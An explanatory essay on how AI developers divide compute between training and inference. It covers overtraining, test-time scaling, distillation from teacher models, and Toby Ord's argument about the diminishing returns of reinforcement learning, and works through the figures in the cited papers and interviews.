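If one more order of magnitude of training compute can replace two orders of magnitude of inference compute, training should take two-thirds of the total. Erdil checks this with a budget of 300 units. Starting from an even split, using 0.1 orders of magnitude more training compute and 0.2 orders of magnitude less inference compute lowers the total to about 283. Starting from 200 units of training and 100 of inference, the same change raises it to about 315.

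The result does not depend much on the exact exchange rate. Putting the rates from the second table into the formula gives training shares between 37% and 67%. One kind of compute would be ten times the other only if the exchange rate were ten to one.

The exchange rate that matters is the one at the developer's current position, which can differ a lot from the average over the whole exchange. In overtraining, the rate is about one to one when the model has a little under half the compute-optimal number of parameters. At a fifth of that number, each further 1% off inference takes more than 5% extra training, and the formula then puts over 80% of the compute into inference. A company with enormous demand that had already overtrained as far as was sensible, and had no other way to save, would be right to spend most of its compute on inference. Erdil names this as the most likely way for the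 parity result to fail.

The argument also assumes that the company knows its demand before it trains. Take a company that spends 10 units on training because it expects to spend 10 on inference, and then gets a tenth of the users. It has spent 11 units in all. With the right forecast it would have spent about 3.2 on each, or 6.3 in total. And the argument has one model serving all the demand, whereas companies run several models at once and replace each within months, which leaves less time to earn back a long training run. (Erdil also leaves out that compute gets cheaper over time, which favors the spending that comes later.)

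The company accounts fit the result only loosely. The research shares at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 were within the range the formula gives, but those at MiniMax and Z.ai, which had fewer customers, were well above it. All of these shares include experiments. If final training runs were still about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending, it spent about ten times as much on inference as on those runs. Whether to count experiments is debatable, because they also improve the model that users get. OpenAI's research share was also falling as demand grew, whereas under parity research and inference spending would have grown together, so the even split in 2025 may have been temporary.

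### Choosing the model for the demand

The parity argument describes how much to spend, and a developer also needs to know what size of model to train. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked this out by reversing Hoffmann's problem. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest error. Sardana and colleagues fixed the error and looked for the N and D that minimize compute over the model's whole life:

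6 × N × D + 2 × N × (inference tokens)

When a model will process far fewer tokens than it trained on, compute-optimal training is still about right. As demand grows, training a smaller model on more data uses less total compute. To match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters while serving 10 trillion tokens, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" recommends training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28% of total compute. The paper uses the old scaling-law constants, so the exact savings are unreliable, but the new constants also favor a smaller model trained on more data.

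They found larger savings in dollars than in FLOP because they assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. For a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of inference, using that model takes 1.3% more compute than the best choice but costs 36% more money. Overtraining can therefore save money at lower inference volumes than the first table suggests, although the difference is smaller for providers that batch many requests together, because their chips run well above 1% of peak speed.

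Sardana and colleagues also tested whether overtraining keeps working at extreme ratios, since Hoffmann's runs had mostly stopped at about 100 tokens per parameter. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The error kept falling throughout, though only the smallest model went past 1,000. It fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts, so such formulas overestimate the benefit of overtraining. This also affects the break-even points in the first table, especially in the bottom rows.

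This work assumed that a model answers each question once. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated attempts. They work at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford, and call their formulas Train-to-Test scaling laws. One version adds a term for the number of attempts k to the familiar formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

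A developer now has two compute budgets, one for training (6 × N × D) and one for inference (2 × N × k), and chooses the model size N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Sardana's developer used a smaller model to reduce inference compute. Here the developer uses the saved compute for more attempts, which is another reason to make the model small.

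Roberts and colleagues fitted this formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. To test it outside the range of ordinary experiments, they fitted it to 85 existing models and predicted the results of 21 heavily overtrained models they had trained themselves. The predictions were off by an average of 2.8% for the version above and 8.4% for a second version, which predicts accuracy directly.

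They then compared the best overtrained model with the best conventional one on eight tasks, at equal training and inference budgets. Within the inference budget, a 901-million-parameter model could make one attempt and a 37-million-parameter model about 27. The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. On a test of simple arithmetic reasoning, the 37-million-parameter model solved 57.9% of the problems, against 18.4% for the 901-million-parameter one. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the overtrained model scored 49.9%, against 27.3% for the conventional one. The advantage remained after further training on specific tasks, although the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat smaller.

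All the models in these experiments are tiny compared with commercial ones, and some of the winning scores are too low to mean much, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions. Some of the rival models were also weak for their size, because at that training budget a 901-million-parameter model is trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual recommendation.

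The bigger problem is that the scoring passes a model if any of its attempts is right, while in real use something has to recognize the right one. Tests can do this for a program, but anyone who could pick the right last word for a passage out of 27 guesses could supply it without the model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses simplified mathematics to analyze the more realistic case, where a second model scores the attempts and picks one. In this analysis, extra inference beats extra training when the scoring is good and the task is fairly easy, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

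### A tenth of the training compute on GPQA Diamond

Exchange rates also matter to people who want to regulate AI by limiting training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model below the limit could match a much larger one by using more inference, the ban would be less effective. Ruiloba Portilla studied this as a fellow in MIRI's technical governance program.

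Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by the models' training compute, then averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference in exchange for one less of training, in line with the 2023 estimates. But 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25.

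The comparison also counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups of models were compute-optimal, the ones with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters. Their inference compute would then be only four or five times higher, a much better exchange than the token count suggests. The real figure is uncertain because of mixtures of experts, overtraining, and the use of outside estimates of training compute for most closed models. The two groups may also differ in age, and newer models tend to do more with the same compute.

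Even so, more inference compute can make up for less training compute only up to a point. In every group, scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every test at every token budget. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench the smaller model gained more, perhaps because it was already capable of doing the tasks. Ruiloba Portilla measured these gains from only two reasoning settings per model.

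Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, got a different result by controlling the difficulty of the problems. They gave five reasoning models from one family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, simple tasks such as adding up a list of numbers, and steadily lengthened the lists. Each model's success rate fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. On the fitted curve, the smallest model could typically handle about 26 numbers and the largest about 360. Doubling the parameters increased this length about 1.6-fold.

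On the problems they solved, though, the larger models used about as many tokens as the smaller ones. Extra size in this family made harder problems solvable without shortening the answers to problems the smaller models could already solve. A developer with easy problems can therefore save money with the small model, which uses about as many tokens and costs less per token. On harder problems, the small model gave longer answers, but its success rate still fell. The models were distilled and the tasks were artificial, so the finding may not carry over to GPQA, where a model that lacks one way of answering a question may find another by reasoning for longer.

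### Facts and skills the model doesn't have

More attempts help only if each has some chance of success, since 1 − (1 − p)^k is zero for any k when p is zero. A model's average score on a test doesn't show how that chance varies between questions. A model that scores 10% might have a 10% chance on every question, in which case ten attempts would raise its score to 65%. It might instead always answer the same tenth of the questions correctly and never the rest, and then ten attempts would leave it at 10%. Roberts and colleagues account for the spread in difficulty because a calculation from the average alone would overstate the benefit of repeated attempts.

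Facts are the clearest example of something that extra inference compute can't replace. A person can add a hundred numbers by taking more time, but can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) make the same point mathematically in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. A trained model that thinks for longer is only processing what it already contains, so thinking can't add information about an arbitrary fact. They tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without web access or other tools. For most of the models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. For example, o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens and scored about the same.

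Longer reasoning made some models worse. On one test, SimpleQA, it raised gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers by about 25 percentage points. About 95% of the new errors were on questions the model had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one example, the model first guessed that a researcher had won an honor "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year.

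Other researchers have found that thinking does help with facts that the model has stored but can't easily retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the fact and asked it to continue. To test retrieval, they asked ordinary questions about the fact in several wordings. The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to retrieve 25% to 33% of them. Across the models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly retrievable. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also finds that reasoning widens the range of facts a model can produce.

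The two sets of results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of having a reasoning model think for longer, and they note that some thinking can still be better than none. The first stretch of reasoning seems to retrieve most of what the model can retrieve, and the rest mainly produces more guesses.

Calderon and colleagues found that making a model larger increases the number of facts it stores, though it doesn't necessarily make them easier to retrieve. A developer who chooses a small model and overtrains it therefore gives up some stored facts. An average error score can hide this loss, because rare facts make up little of the text on which developers measure error. The developer can give the small model a search engine, but this again adds compute at inference, since the model has to read what it finds.

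Models can also lack skills. Villalobos and Atkinson gave the example of knowing how to rhyme, and excluded such abilities from their exchange rates. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which a model can't learn rare, complex tasks even from unlimited data, because the common tasks use up its capacity. Neither longer training nor more inference can make up for a model that is too small for such tasks.

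## The view that large models make cheap models possible

A small model trained on ordinary text stores fewer facts than a large one, and if it is too small it may never learn rare skills. Some researchers think much of this problem lies in the text, and that a stronger model can fix it. On this view, a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run should first train a large one, then use it to write or grade the small one's training material.

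Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in July 2024, just after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini. That cheap model scored 82% on MMLU, ahead of the small models Google and Anthropic were selling. In a post reprinted on the blog New Savanna (2024), Karpathy predicted that very small models, perhaps no bigger than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, would think well and reliably. But he argued that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller", because developers need the large ones to prepare training data for the small ones.

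### What the argument assumes

Karpathy's argument works only if a small network can hold the skill, raw web text is a poor way to teach it, and only a stronger model can supply something better.

Karpathy thinks today's models are large mainly because training makes them memorize the internet, and that a model that only had to reason could be much smaller. Learning to predict the next word of arbitrary web pages rewards memorizing them. Models can even recite the random-looking codes that a standard security function produces from common numbers. In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters could eventually hold a productive conversation and look up the facts it lacked. Patel thought even that might be too large, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was already far better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion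 parameters.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that skill and knowledge can be separated so cleanly. He argues that a person with the same raw intelligence who knew far less would in practice be kind of dumb. Karpathy partly agrees, and would leave the small model some basic knowledge so that it doesn't have to look up everything. They disagree about how much it should keep, which matters for cost because every stored fact takes up parameters that the developer pays to run on every token.

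The complaint about web text is easier to accept. A forum post that works out how much acid to add to a swimming pool might contain a short piece of reasoning along with a brand name, a username, a date and a joke about the neighbor. A model that learns to predict the whole post uses capacity on all of it. Karpathy calls reasoning and knowledge "entangled" in such data. A stronger model could rewrite the post as a clean worked problem, or write a hundred similar problems with different numbers.

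People could do this rewriting too, so the claim that only a stronger model can do it is about scale and price. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture for a course on how developers refine models after their main training, Lambert estimates that one human judgment about which of two answers is better costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. A million judgments would then cost at least $1 million from people and under $10,000 from a model. Lambert says the model must be at about the level of GPT-4, and that earlier models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo were too unreliable to write or check training data. This is good evidence that the helper must be capable, though it doesn't show that it must be larger than the model it helps.

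### "Impossible without" and "cheaper with"

Karpathy's "have to" makes the strong claim that nobody can get the good small model without the larger one. A weaker claim is that the larger model makes the small one arrive sooner or cost less. If the strong claim is true, cheap models would soon stop improving if nobody trained large ones. If only the weaker claim is true, they would keep improving, but more slowly or at greater expense. Even if the strong claim is true, not every company needs its own large model, since it might learn from a rival's.

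Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says a developer needs a frontier model in order to distill it into a smaller one. In a February 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he said this is why Google builds both large Pro models and small, fast Flash models, and that it is "not like an either or choice". He said distillation gets a small model very close to the largest one's performance, and that for several generations each new Flash model had matched or beaten the previous Pro.

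Dean has inside knowledge of how Google makes its models. But a new Flash model also benefits from a year of improvements in data, design and training methods, and Dean did not separate their effects from the teacher's. The pattern therefore fits the strong claim and the weak one equally well. To distinguish the two claims, researchers have to train small models for the same skills without a teacher.

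### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to compress many models into one. Google had 300 million labeled images and found that it got better results by training about 50 specialist models, including one good at mammals and another good at indoor scenes. Running 50 models for every image was impractical, so Dean, Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals trained a single model to imitate them all.

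For language, the method uses the fact that a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary training shows the model only the token that did come next. Distillation shows it the teacher's whole list of probabilities. At each position the student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −Σ q(k) × log p(k)

Here q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, p(k) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

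Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a" and only three words can follow. The last two columns of the table show how training pushes the student's score for each word. With this kind of loss, the push is proportional to the target minus the student's current probability.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push if the text has "mug" | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
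| cup | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| shoe | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

In ordinary training, the student sees "mug" and learns that "cup" was wrong, almost as wrong as "shoe". With the teacher's probabilities, it learns that "cup" is a good answer, slightly better than it had predicted, and that "shoe" is a bad one. It would need many sentences about coffee to learn this from raw text. The student's loss against the teacher's probabilities is about 0.95 (using natural logarithms), and the lowest it could reach is 0.75, because the teacher spreads its probability over several words. The gap of 0.20 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

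Developers often flatten both lists before comparing them so that the unlikely words count for more, a step called temperature scaling. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. Dean says the extra information in the lists lets a small model keep improving over many passes through the same data, which helps a developer who has little text.

The method requires the student and teacher to divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise their lists don't line up. Lambert thinks this is part of why the method does well inside a company's own family of models. The teacher must also process every token that the student trains on. By the two rules of thumb, a teacher ten times the student's size takes 20 FLOP per student parameter on each token, while training the student takes 6. Using the teacher throughout training would raise the total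 to 26 FLOP, more than four times the compute of training the student alone. Overtraining needs far more, about 15 times as much compute, to match a model five times the size.

### Learning from what the teacher writes

Developers can also have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as if they were ordinary text. In principle the student would match the teacher's probabilities for whole answers, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible answers of ten tokens, far too many to sum over. So the teacher writes one likely answer to each question, and the student learns to predict it token by token.

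This method needs much less access to the teacher. Anyone who can read its answers can train on them, and the two models can use different tokens. When people say that one company has distilled another's model, they usually mean this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this method to teach small Qwen and Llama models from the written reasoning of R1, its large reasoning model. This is harder with most closed reasoning models because their developers stopped showing customers the full reasoning, so people more often use open-weight teachers.

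The student can learn from a relatively small amount of text. According to Lambert, Alpaca, an early set of model-written answers from Stanford, had about 10 million tokens in 2023, and OpenThoughts 3, a set for teaching reasoning, had about 10 billion in 2025. Even the larger set is less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. A small set can be enough because the student has already been through its main training and mostly needs to learn how to use what it learned there.

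The weakness is that the student trains on text it would not have written. If it makes an error on one token in a thousand, it will make about one error in a thousand-token answer. It must then continue a text unlike any the teacher wrote, which makes further errors more likely and may spoil the rest of the answer. If the chance of an error is ε and the answer has L tokens, there are about ε × L errors and each can spoil up to L tokens, so the number of spoiled tokens can grow with ε × L². Doubling the length of the answers can quadruple that number. This matters more than it used to because reasoning models write very long answers.

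### Correcting the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write and the teacher grade. The student answers a question, and the teacher then reads the answer and gives its own probability for each token the student chose. The student's score for a token is

log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability)

In the coffee example, a student that writes "mug" scores log 0.70 − log 0.50, or about +0.34. "Cup" scores +0.22 and "shoe" scores −1.79. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Because the teacher's corrections come at the points where the student actually goes wrong, the damage from slips grows with ε × L instead of ε × L². (Lambert warns that this result comes from work on training agents by imitation and is only an analogy for language models.)

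The scores in the example average −0.32 over the student's own choices. Negating this gives 0.32, which is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but in the other direction. The direction changes what the student learns. Training on the teacher's text penalizes the student for leaving out anything the teacher might write, so a small student spreads its limited capacity across too many possible answers. When the teacher grades the student's text, the student is penalized only for writing things the teacher wouldn't, so it can concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers. This often works well for a model with little capacity, although it loses some variety.

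Developers care about how distillation compares with reinforcement learning, which usually gives one grade for a whole attempt. Karpathy described that to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". Thousands of tokens get a single number, and training reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt along with the right ones. In distillation, a teacher model grades every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of developers' technical reports, says that for the Qwen3 models on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. *Filter, Then Reweight* (2026) used a teacher with 30 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The student averaged 58.7% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 60.8% with a version that filters and weights the teacher's corrections, well ahead of reinforcement learning.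 Fine-tuning on written answers barely improved on the starting model.

### Who uses which kind

The table combines the Hugging Face survey with the technical reports of three 2026 models: *Motif 3*, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* and *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, which describes a model for reading text in images of documents. It also includes the service described in Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, which lets customers use one Gemini model to teach another. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 date from 2025.

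| Model | Teacher | Kind of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, and probably Gemma 4 (Google) | a large Google model | matching probabilities |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as customized by customers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | the teacher's answers and reasoning |
| Qwen3, small versions (Alibaba) | a larger Qwen3 | on-policy |
| OvisOCR3, 0.8 billion parameters | specialists with 4 billion parameters | on-policy |
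| DeepSeek-V4 | a specialist for each field | on-policy |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | a specialist for each field | on-policy |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | more than ten specialists | on-policy |
| Motif 3 | seven specialists | on-policy |
| Solar Open 2 | twelve specialists | on-policy |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | an earlier version of itself | on-policy |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | itself, with a hint | self-distillation |

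Only the first four rows clearly show a large model teaching a small one. In most of the others, according to Hugging Face, the teachers are specialists the same size as the student. Developers train specialists because reinforcement learning in one field tends to damage skills learned in another. They start from one model, train a separate copy for mathematics, another for programming and so on, and then distill the copies into a single model. For Motif 3, the student wrote the attempts, the specialist for each subject graded them token by token, and the developers switched off the usual rewards for correct answers.

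GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model to restore skills lost in later training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor had a judge look for common mistakes in the model's attempts and insert a hint at each one. The model with the hint then taught the same model without it.

The spread of distillation in 2026 supports Karpathy's view less than it seems to. These developers needed a teacher that was better than the student at something, and they mostly got one by specializing a model of the same size.

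A larger teacher can produce a worse student than a smaller one. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on multi-teacher on-policy distillation, trained a Qwen3 student with 30 billion parameters. With a mathematics teacher made from the same model, the student scored 51 and 65 on two sets of problems. With a stronger, unrelated teacher of 235 billion parameters, it scored 46 and 52. When the training method compared several likely tokens at each step, training with the larger teacher collapsed and both scores fell below 1. The larger teacher's probabilities differed so much from the student's that its corrections disrupted training. Such a teacher may work better in another role, such as writing training text. DeepSeek's R1 taught Qwen and Llama models that way, although they came from different model families.

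### What a teacher has to earn

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a teacher model that costs $10 per million tokens to run. It then spends another $100 million distilling the teacher into a student that does the same work for $1 per million. The developer saves $9 on every million tokens that the student handles instead of the teacher.

The student costs $100 million and pays for itself after about 11 trillion tokens. The teacher and student together cost $1.1 billion, which takes about 122 trillion tokens to recover. If 300 million people each send one query a day, as in the earlier example, recovering the cost takes a little over five weeks for the student alone and about 13 months for the pair.

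Which figure applies depends on why the developer trained the teacher. If it wanted the teacher anyway, to sell to customers with hard problems or to use in research, it would have spent the billion regardless and only has to recover the cost of the student. If it trained the teacher only to produce this student, the whole $1.1 billion counts, and the company may replace the student before the 13 months are up. A developer can shorten the payback period by distilling several students from one teacher, or by using the teacher to prepare data for the next generation. Having the teacher write the training data costs little by comparison. At $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of worked answers would cost $100,000, and rewriting a trillion tokens of web text would cost $10 million.

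The 122 trillion figure also assumes that the developer has no other way to get a $1 model. If it could train an equally good small model directly for $600 million, the other $500 million would have to be justified by the teacher's other uses. The difference between the strong and the weak claim therefore affects the financial case for the teacher. Overtraining is the obvious alternative, but on ordinary text it can't shrink a model tenfold.

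A real student probably wouldn't match its teacher on everything, particularly rare facts. If the student handles 80% of the tokens and the developer sends the hardest 20% to the teacher, the average cost is $2.80 per million tokens. The saving falls from $9 to $7.20 per million, and the break-even points rise to about 14 trillion and 153 trillion tokens.

### Teachers that nobody can buy

This arithmetic holds even if the developer never sells access to the teacher. A model like GPT-4.5, which was too expensive to serve widely, could still earn back its training cost by making cheaper models better. If chips are scarce, the developer may even do better to keep such a model internal, because generating a few billion tokens to teach smaller models takes far less compute than serving millions of users.

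The leading developers have models stronger than the ones they sell. Dean was asked whether Google was holding back a very large model called Ultra and distilling everything from it. He answered that Google has many kinds of models, some of them internal and not necessarily meant for release, and that it can also distill Flash from Pro. He didn't say which models Google had distilled from which.

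Most developers disclose even less, so outsiders tend to guess how models were trained. A cheaper or more widely available model is not always distilled from a restricted one. For example, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. A strong small model whose developer has published nothing about its training is therefore poor evidence for either side, although Karpathy thinks that almost every small model is distilled.

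### Who teaches the best model

Karpathy describes a "staircase of improvement", in which each model helps to prepare the training data for the next, until developers have something close to a perfect training set. This would explain how the best model in the world can be trained without a better teacher. Its teacher is the previous best model, which only has to turn poor data into good data.

At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3, its earlier reasoning model, to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics better than the raw web could. According to Coconote's transcript of the event, he also predicted that each generation of models would do more of this work for the next. OpenAI gave no figures for how much the curriculum helped.

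A model can also produce training data that is better than its usual work. A developer can have it attempt a hard problem many times, keep a correct solution, and train the next model on it. The next model learns to solve such problems in fewer attempts, so the developer uses inference compute now to make that model cheaper to use later. Any use of repeated attempts requires a way to pick out the good answer. For an essay or a business plan, that takes people or a model that can judge better than it can write.

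This answers the objection about the best model, but it also weakens the case for getting larger first. A developer could in principle climb the staircase with models of constant size, by using more attempts, better checks and hints of the kind Cursor used. A larger model still probably makes each step higher, because it knows more and makes fewer mistakes when it rewrites text.

Karpathy also sees a danger in training models on text that models wrote. Each piece of text may look fine, but ten versions from the same model are nearly identical. Karpathy told Patel that ChatGPT has about three jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own writing gets worse as its output becomes less varied. Lambert considers this worry outdated, because the failures come mostly from a single model training on its own unfiltered output. Developers can avoid them by mixing in human text, using several teacher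 models, and removing duplicates and poor answers. These remedies seem to work for today's models, but they still depend on human writing, and developers have already used much of the best of it.

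## The view that larger training runs are no longer the best use of compute

Each tenfold increase in training compute reduces a model's error by less than the one before. Some researchers conclude that extra compute would be more useful elsewhere. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns, so developers will rely increasingly on running models for longer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the returns to all training compute shrink so fast that people with small budgets will nearly catch up with the leaders.

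### Reading OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute o1 used to answer. Each covered a hundredfold range of compute on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width.

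A hundred times more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the second rate as half the first, so the climb from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more inference but 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

That figure is rounded. A rise of exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase gives a factor of about 4,300. When OpenAI launched o3, it published another chart in which accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning. That slope gives about 7,400. Ord's number is therefore at the top of the range that the charts support, but a lower number wouldn't change the argument much.

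By the same rule, ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about three times more inference. Ord checked this by comparing o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of the tokens that o3 did on a programming test and on GPQA Diamond. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not published that figure.

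Ord also compared two Anthropic models to find where the gains from reinforcement learning come from. Claude Sonnet 3.7 can reason at length, and Anthropic probably built it from Sonnet 3.6, which can't. When their answers were the same length, Sonnet 3.7 was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Ord estimates that this first round of reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training, but customers who want the full benefit pay for the extra tokens with every question.

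### Why the early gains were cheap

Reinforcement learning still gave a large benefit for little extra compute, because developers started with so little of it. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes total training compute, counting pre-training (the main training on ordinary text) as 1. By Ord's rule, each increase cuts the inference needed for a given score by about 68%. The last column divides the extra training compute by that saving, as in the earlier calculation for overtraining.

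| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total | Break-even lifetime inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.1 | from 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times | 0.13 |
| from 0.1 to 1 | from 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times | 1.3 |
| from 1 to 10 | from 2 to 11 | 5.5 times | 13 |
| from 10 to 100 | from 11 to 101 | 9.2 times | 130 |

If the earlier 100-billion-parameter model, with its break-even point of 30 trillion tokens, serves 300 million queries of 1,000 tokens a day, the step in the second row breaks even in a little over four months. The step in the third row takes more than three and a half years, and developers replace their models much sooner than that. With queries of 10,000 tokens, which are common for reasoning models, the third row also breaks even in about four months. So a developer with enough demand could rationally go well beyond the point where reinforcement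 learning uses as much compute as pre-training.

A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He thought they might get another jump or two in reasoning from scaling up reinforcement learning by a factor of 10 or 100, but that the cheap gains would then be over.

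Ord also estimates the cost of gaining a whole new generation through reinforcement learning. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute, which by the exchange rates in the earlier section is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Matching that gain with reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord reckons that developers had already managed about one such increase by late 2025 while at most doubling their training costs, but that another would multiply total training costs by about a million.

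But the estimate chains several rough exchange rates, and an error in any of them changes the exponent. If reinforcement learning scaled as well as inference does, the factor would be 1,000 instead of a million.

Ord still thinks developers should spend compute on training. In a February 2026 forum discussion, Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that companies should balance their spending according to how much doubling each use of compute improves a model. He suggested a ratio of perhaps 3 to 1 to 2 for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. The ratio follows from his exchange rates, in which a GPT-sized step takes two orders of magnitude of pre-training, six of reinforcement learning or three of inference. The gains per order of magnitude are therefore in the ratio 1/2 to 1/6 to 1/3. Pre-training and reinforcement learning would together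 get two-thirds of the compute.

Ord expects the pre-training share to fall as good text runs out, and thinks extra compute will contribute roughly half as much to AI progress. He expected progress to slow noticeably from 2027 onward.

### How firm the figures are

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's newsletter that February. Denain agrees that, on tasks the model can already do, more inference is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible mostly by letting the model write longer outputs. He and Ord disagree about how long the cost lasts and how reliable the factor of 10,000 is.

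Denain points to how quickly the cost of a given level of AI capability falls. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model did the job for $50,000, and the cost fell tenfold each year, the same work would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Denain adds that the fall may slow, because very small models may never be capable agents and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

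The falling cost of reasoning is good evidence against the view that reasoning will stay expensive, but it doesn't help a customer who wants the newest abilities now. It also gives developers a reason to train models, since part of the fall comes from distillation and from training models to reason in fewer words.

Denain objects to the factor of 10,000 because Ord read slopes off a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord later found a labeled version of the o1 chart that confirms the hundredfold range, so the missing numbers are no longer a problem, but the small number of points still is. The training curves come from one company and one mathematics contest, and nobody outside the company can see what else changed between models.

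Denain's best point is that the slope depends on the method. In a study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scale, Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. If a better method doubled the slope in Ord's charts, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, the same factor as for inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on o1 and o3, because reinforcement learning was then a small part of the total cost. Better methods and training tasks have probably improved the slope since, but no leading developer has published a recent curve, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

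### Bigger bills and bigger tasks

METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon has been growing exponentially. Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) whether the cost of an hour's worth of work was rising too.

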